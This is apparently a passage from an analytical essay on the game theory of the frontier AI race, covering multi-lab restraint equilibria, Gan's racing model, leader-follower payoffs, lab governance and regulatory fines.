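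If the difference is real, publishing the estimates may not remove it. Aumann showed in 1976 that people with a *common prior*, whose probabilities differ only because they have seen different evidence, can't disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge. Labs that keep disagreeing openly must therefore differ in more than their evidence, and further test results might not lead them to agree. They may, for example, differ in how they judge arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

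The labs could still make a deal, because they value restraint differently. Suppose lab B, which puts *d* at 0.5, agrees to pay lab A 20 if lab A restrains, whether or not lab B does too. If both restrain, lab A gets 70 and lab B gets 30. Lab A would get only 64 by racing alone, and lab B only 20. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium that each lab prefers to mutual racing. But someone would have to enforce the payment, and antitrust law would probably forbid a company from paying its competitor to slow down.

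### More than two labs

A third lab makes the conditions for equilibrium much more demanding. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's conjectures. The labs must also agree on whether their rivals' choices are correlated, not just on how likely each rival is to restrain. Suppose lab A thinks that labs B and C each have a 70% chance of restraining, and that restraint works only if all three labs restrain. If B and C always act alike, the chance that both restrain is 70%, and lab A should restrain. If they act independently, the chance is only 49%, and lab A should race.

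The problem grows with the number of rivals. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, so each had five counterparts, although Nvidia is known mainly for its chips. If each of five rivals independently holds back with probability 0.9, all of them do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A lab that needs 60% confidence that all five will hold back would therefore race, even though it is 90% confident in each one. If all five instead followed the same public rule, and the only doubt was whether that rule would hold, the chance that they all hold back could stay at 90%.

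This calculation understates how hard restraint is to sustain, because it keeps the threshold at 60%. With more labs, each gets a smaller share of the prize under mutual restraint, so it has less to lose by racing. Suppose a lone racer still takes 80% of the prize, however many rivals it has. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if *d* is at least 0.375 with two labs, 0.58 with three and 0.79 with six. With six labs, even a 50% chance of disaster would not sustain restraint unless a lone racer's share fell to a third or less, or the labs regarded disaster as worse than getting nothing.

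The two-lab model may still be adequate if only two companies are near the frontier. A lab that is years behind does not undermine its rivals' restraint if it can't build anything dangerous in the meantime.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

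In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, much like the players in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win, as Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

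Giving each firm more chips or other resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on which side of the critical size the industry is on. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a government limit on computing power could increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, and so can a cautious public competitor. Both results are about existential risk and the race to AGI, so they don't settle whether customers would be better off with fewer AI companies.

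### How strong the incentives are

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to estimate the size of the incentives to race. In its model, several labs pass through a period of rapid progress, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, spends another 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If none occurs, labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

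Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist. Gan defines the *value of a month* as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the *cumulative hazard*, the total of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. In equilibrium, each lab slows down until the value of a month falls to

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would keep slowing them down until the value of a month was only 0.25%.

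This gap has two causes. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which accounts for 0.5 percentage points, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. The table shows the model's results without one or both causes, or with a different number of labs.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
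| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability. Gan then chose κ to fit these figures. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for labs to race this hard, not that they will. A lab one year ahead of a rival would need 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

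The contest's estimated importance also depends on the order in which changes are made. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

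Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because labs would spend more than 50% on capability even without a prize for speed. The survey medians of 5 to 10% are in that range. Gan argues that this model should use a higher figure than such estimates because it assumes that a period of very fast progress happens.

Gan names several limits of the analysis. In the model, the labs can't change their pace as they go, their spending on safety is fixed, and the payoffs leave out revenue from customers. Computing power grows at a set rate whatever the labs do, and safety research doesn't speed up as total computing power grows. The model also leaves out how sharing capabilities at home would interact with access from abroad. The calibration is illustrative, and the numerical checks don't prove that each equilibrium is the only one.

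The fixed pace matters most for the choice between equilibria. In Gan's model, labs that follow the common rule would each gain by speeding up, so restraint is not an equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs can respond when a rival speeds up, and pacing can be an equilibrium. The labs in the two models differ in other ways too, but a model in which labs can't react leaves out one of the main reasons for restraint.

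Restraint by one lab still helps in Gan's model. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their spending on capability from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

### Leaders and followers

The running example also assumes that the labs are equally placed. Suppose instead that lab A is ahead. If both labs make the same choice, they split the prize 60 to 40 in lab A's favor. If only one lab races, it takes 90% of the prize if it is lab A and 70% if it is lab B. With *d* still at 0.5, the expected payoffs are as follows.

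| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains | 60, 40 | 15, 35 |
| Leader races | 45, 5 | 30, 20 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both still equilibria, but the labs need different levels of confidence in each other to choose restraint. The leader should restrain if it is at least 50% confident that the follower will. The follower needs to be at least 75% confident that the leader will restrain, because it has a smaller share of the prize to protect and more to gain by overtaking. If racing alone would give the follower more than 80% of the prize, racing becomes its dominant strategy, and the leader will race too.

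A lab's commitments can depend on its position. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, does not promise a pause when the company lacks a significant lead. In the table, too, the follower finds restraint harder to justify. A symmetric model can show that two equilibria exist, but not which lab needs persuading.

### Labs are organisations

A payoff table gives each lab one set of preferences, although its directors, investors and staff may disagree. This can be a reasonable simplification. Suppose a lab's three directors put *d* at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and all think there is a 70% chance that the rival will restrain. The first votes to race. The other two vote to restrain, since they need only 60% and 40% confidence that the rival will too. The majority prevails, so the lab acts like a single person who puts *d* at 0.5.

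If the director in the middle leaves and the successor puts *d* at 0.3, racing becomes dominant for two of the three directors, and the lab races even though the technology and the rival haven't changed. To predict the lab's choice, its rival would have to know who sits on the board and how long they will stay. A promise made by one board may also bind the next only weakly.

With three or more options, a lab may have no consistent preferences. Suppose its three directors must decide whether to release a system now, delay it for six weeks, or wait until it passes a test. The first prefers these options in that order. The second prefers the delay, then the test, then release, and the third prefers the test, then release, then the delay. Majorities prefer release to the delay, the delay to the test, and the test to release. No set of payoffs can represent these majority preferences. The decision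 depends on which pair of options the directors vote on first.

Investors can push labs to race or to restrain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI companies, argues that the race for market dominance limits safety investments that might serve a firm's long-term interests, especially at startups under intense pressure to raise revenue. But an investor with equal stakes in both labs would want both to restrain. When *d* is 0.2, the labs' combined payoff is 100 if both restrain and 80 if either or both race. An investor in only one lab would want it to race, because the lab would get 64 by racing alone instead of 50 if both restrain.

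Employees can affect payoffs by threatening to leave. If a lab that raced alone would lose staff worth 15 to it, the loss would work like the penalty of 15 considered earlier. If this were true of both labs, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the US government rather than threatening to leave, which suggests that many of them did not think they could stop the race from inside their companies.

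According to Gan, the White House accord asks companies to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results of their safety audits. If such a committee could stop a training run, rivals would have to predict both its decisions and the chief executive's.

People in the same lab may also know or believe different things. A safety team may have evidence that *d* is high, while the people who decide on the next training run have not seen it or don't believe it. Treating the lab as a single player assumes that what its staff know reaches the people who choose.

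### Predicting, explaining and redesigning the race

Whether these omissions matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether people actually do so. People use models of AI races to predict what labs will do, to explain why a bad outcome persists, and to find changes that would improve it.

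Equilibrium analysis relies most heavily on its assumptions when it is used for prediction. If racing is dominant, a forecaster needs to know only how each lab ranks the outcomes and that it will act on that ranking. In a stag hunt, the payoffs alone don't rule out any outcome, so the forecaster also needs to know what each lab expects of the other and whether those expectations match. A forecast can also fail because the payoffs change. From its model of the race between countries, for example, RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development, but says the model doesn't capture the full complexity of the race. A new treaty or a frightening accident could change those incentives.

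It is easier to explain why labs keep racing. Each lab can see from its rival's products that the rival is racing. By Aumann and Brandenburger's first result, the labs then need only be rational and know their own payoffs for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. This explanation works as long as each lab does better by racing than by falling behind, which is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

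This explanation also holds across much of the disputed range of *d*, since a lab in the running example prefers to match a racing rival whenever *d* is below 1. It would fail if a second lab's racing added enough further danger.

Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock and in a stag hunt. Explaining a race as an equilibrium therefore doesn't establish whether reassurance would be enough to stop the labs or whether the payoffs would have to change. If both labs have always raced, their past behavior doesn't show how either would respond to a restrained rival.

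Anyone redesigning the game needs to know how labs would respond to incentives that don't exist yet. Gan's analysis of the White House accord shows how much can depend on that response. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Suppose it led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. This would greatly reduce the danger if the labs kept to their old pace, but in the model they respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

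Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, based on a model in which labs choose a fixed pace and restraint isn't an equilibrium. If the labs are instead in a stag hunt, audits could slow them down without a legal limit by reassuring each lab about its rival, provided the audits revealed something about speed.

Labs can also try to change the game themselves by asking for regulation. In the Harris School of Public Policy's article, Bueno de Mesquita says that such requests need not be purely public-spirited, because common rules can relieve companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company may sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. (Critics who suspect a cartel have a less charitable explanation.)

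A designer can make up for some ignorance by choosing a large intervention. Suppose a regulator in the running example fines any lab that races, whatever its rival does. A fine of more than 30 makes restraint dominant at every value of *d*, because a lab never gains more than 30 by racing. Its payoff changes from 50 to at most 80 against a restrained rival, and from at most 20 to at most 50 against a racing one. With the fine, the labs no longer need to agree about the danger, know each other's beliefs or trust each other. All three directors in the earlier example would vote for restraint. The same fine also works when one lab is ahead.

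The designer still needs an upper limit on what racing is worth to a lab. If a regulator catches only half of the labs that race, the fine has to be more than 60. With six labs and a lone racer that takes 80% of the prize, the fine has to be more than about 63 even if the regulator catches every lab that races. If racing also makes the prize larger, the fine has to be larger still. A fine this large would stop labs from racing even if *d* were zero, in which case faster development would endanger nobody and might bring new medicines sooner. The designer can predict how labs will respond to the fine without estimating the danger, but needs that estimate to decide whether to impose it.
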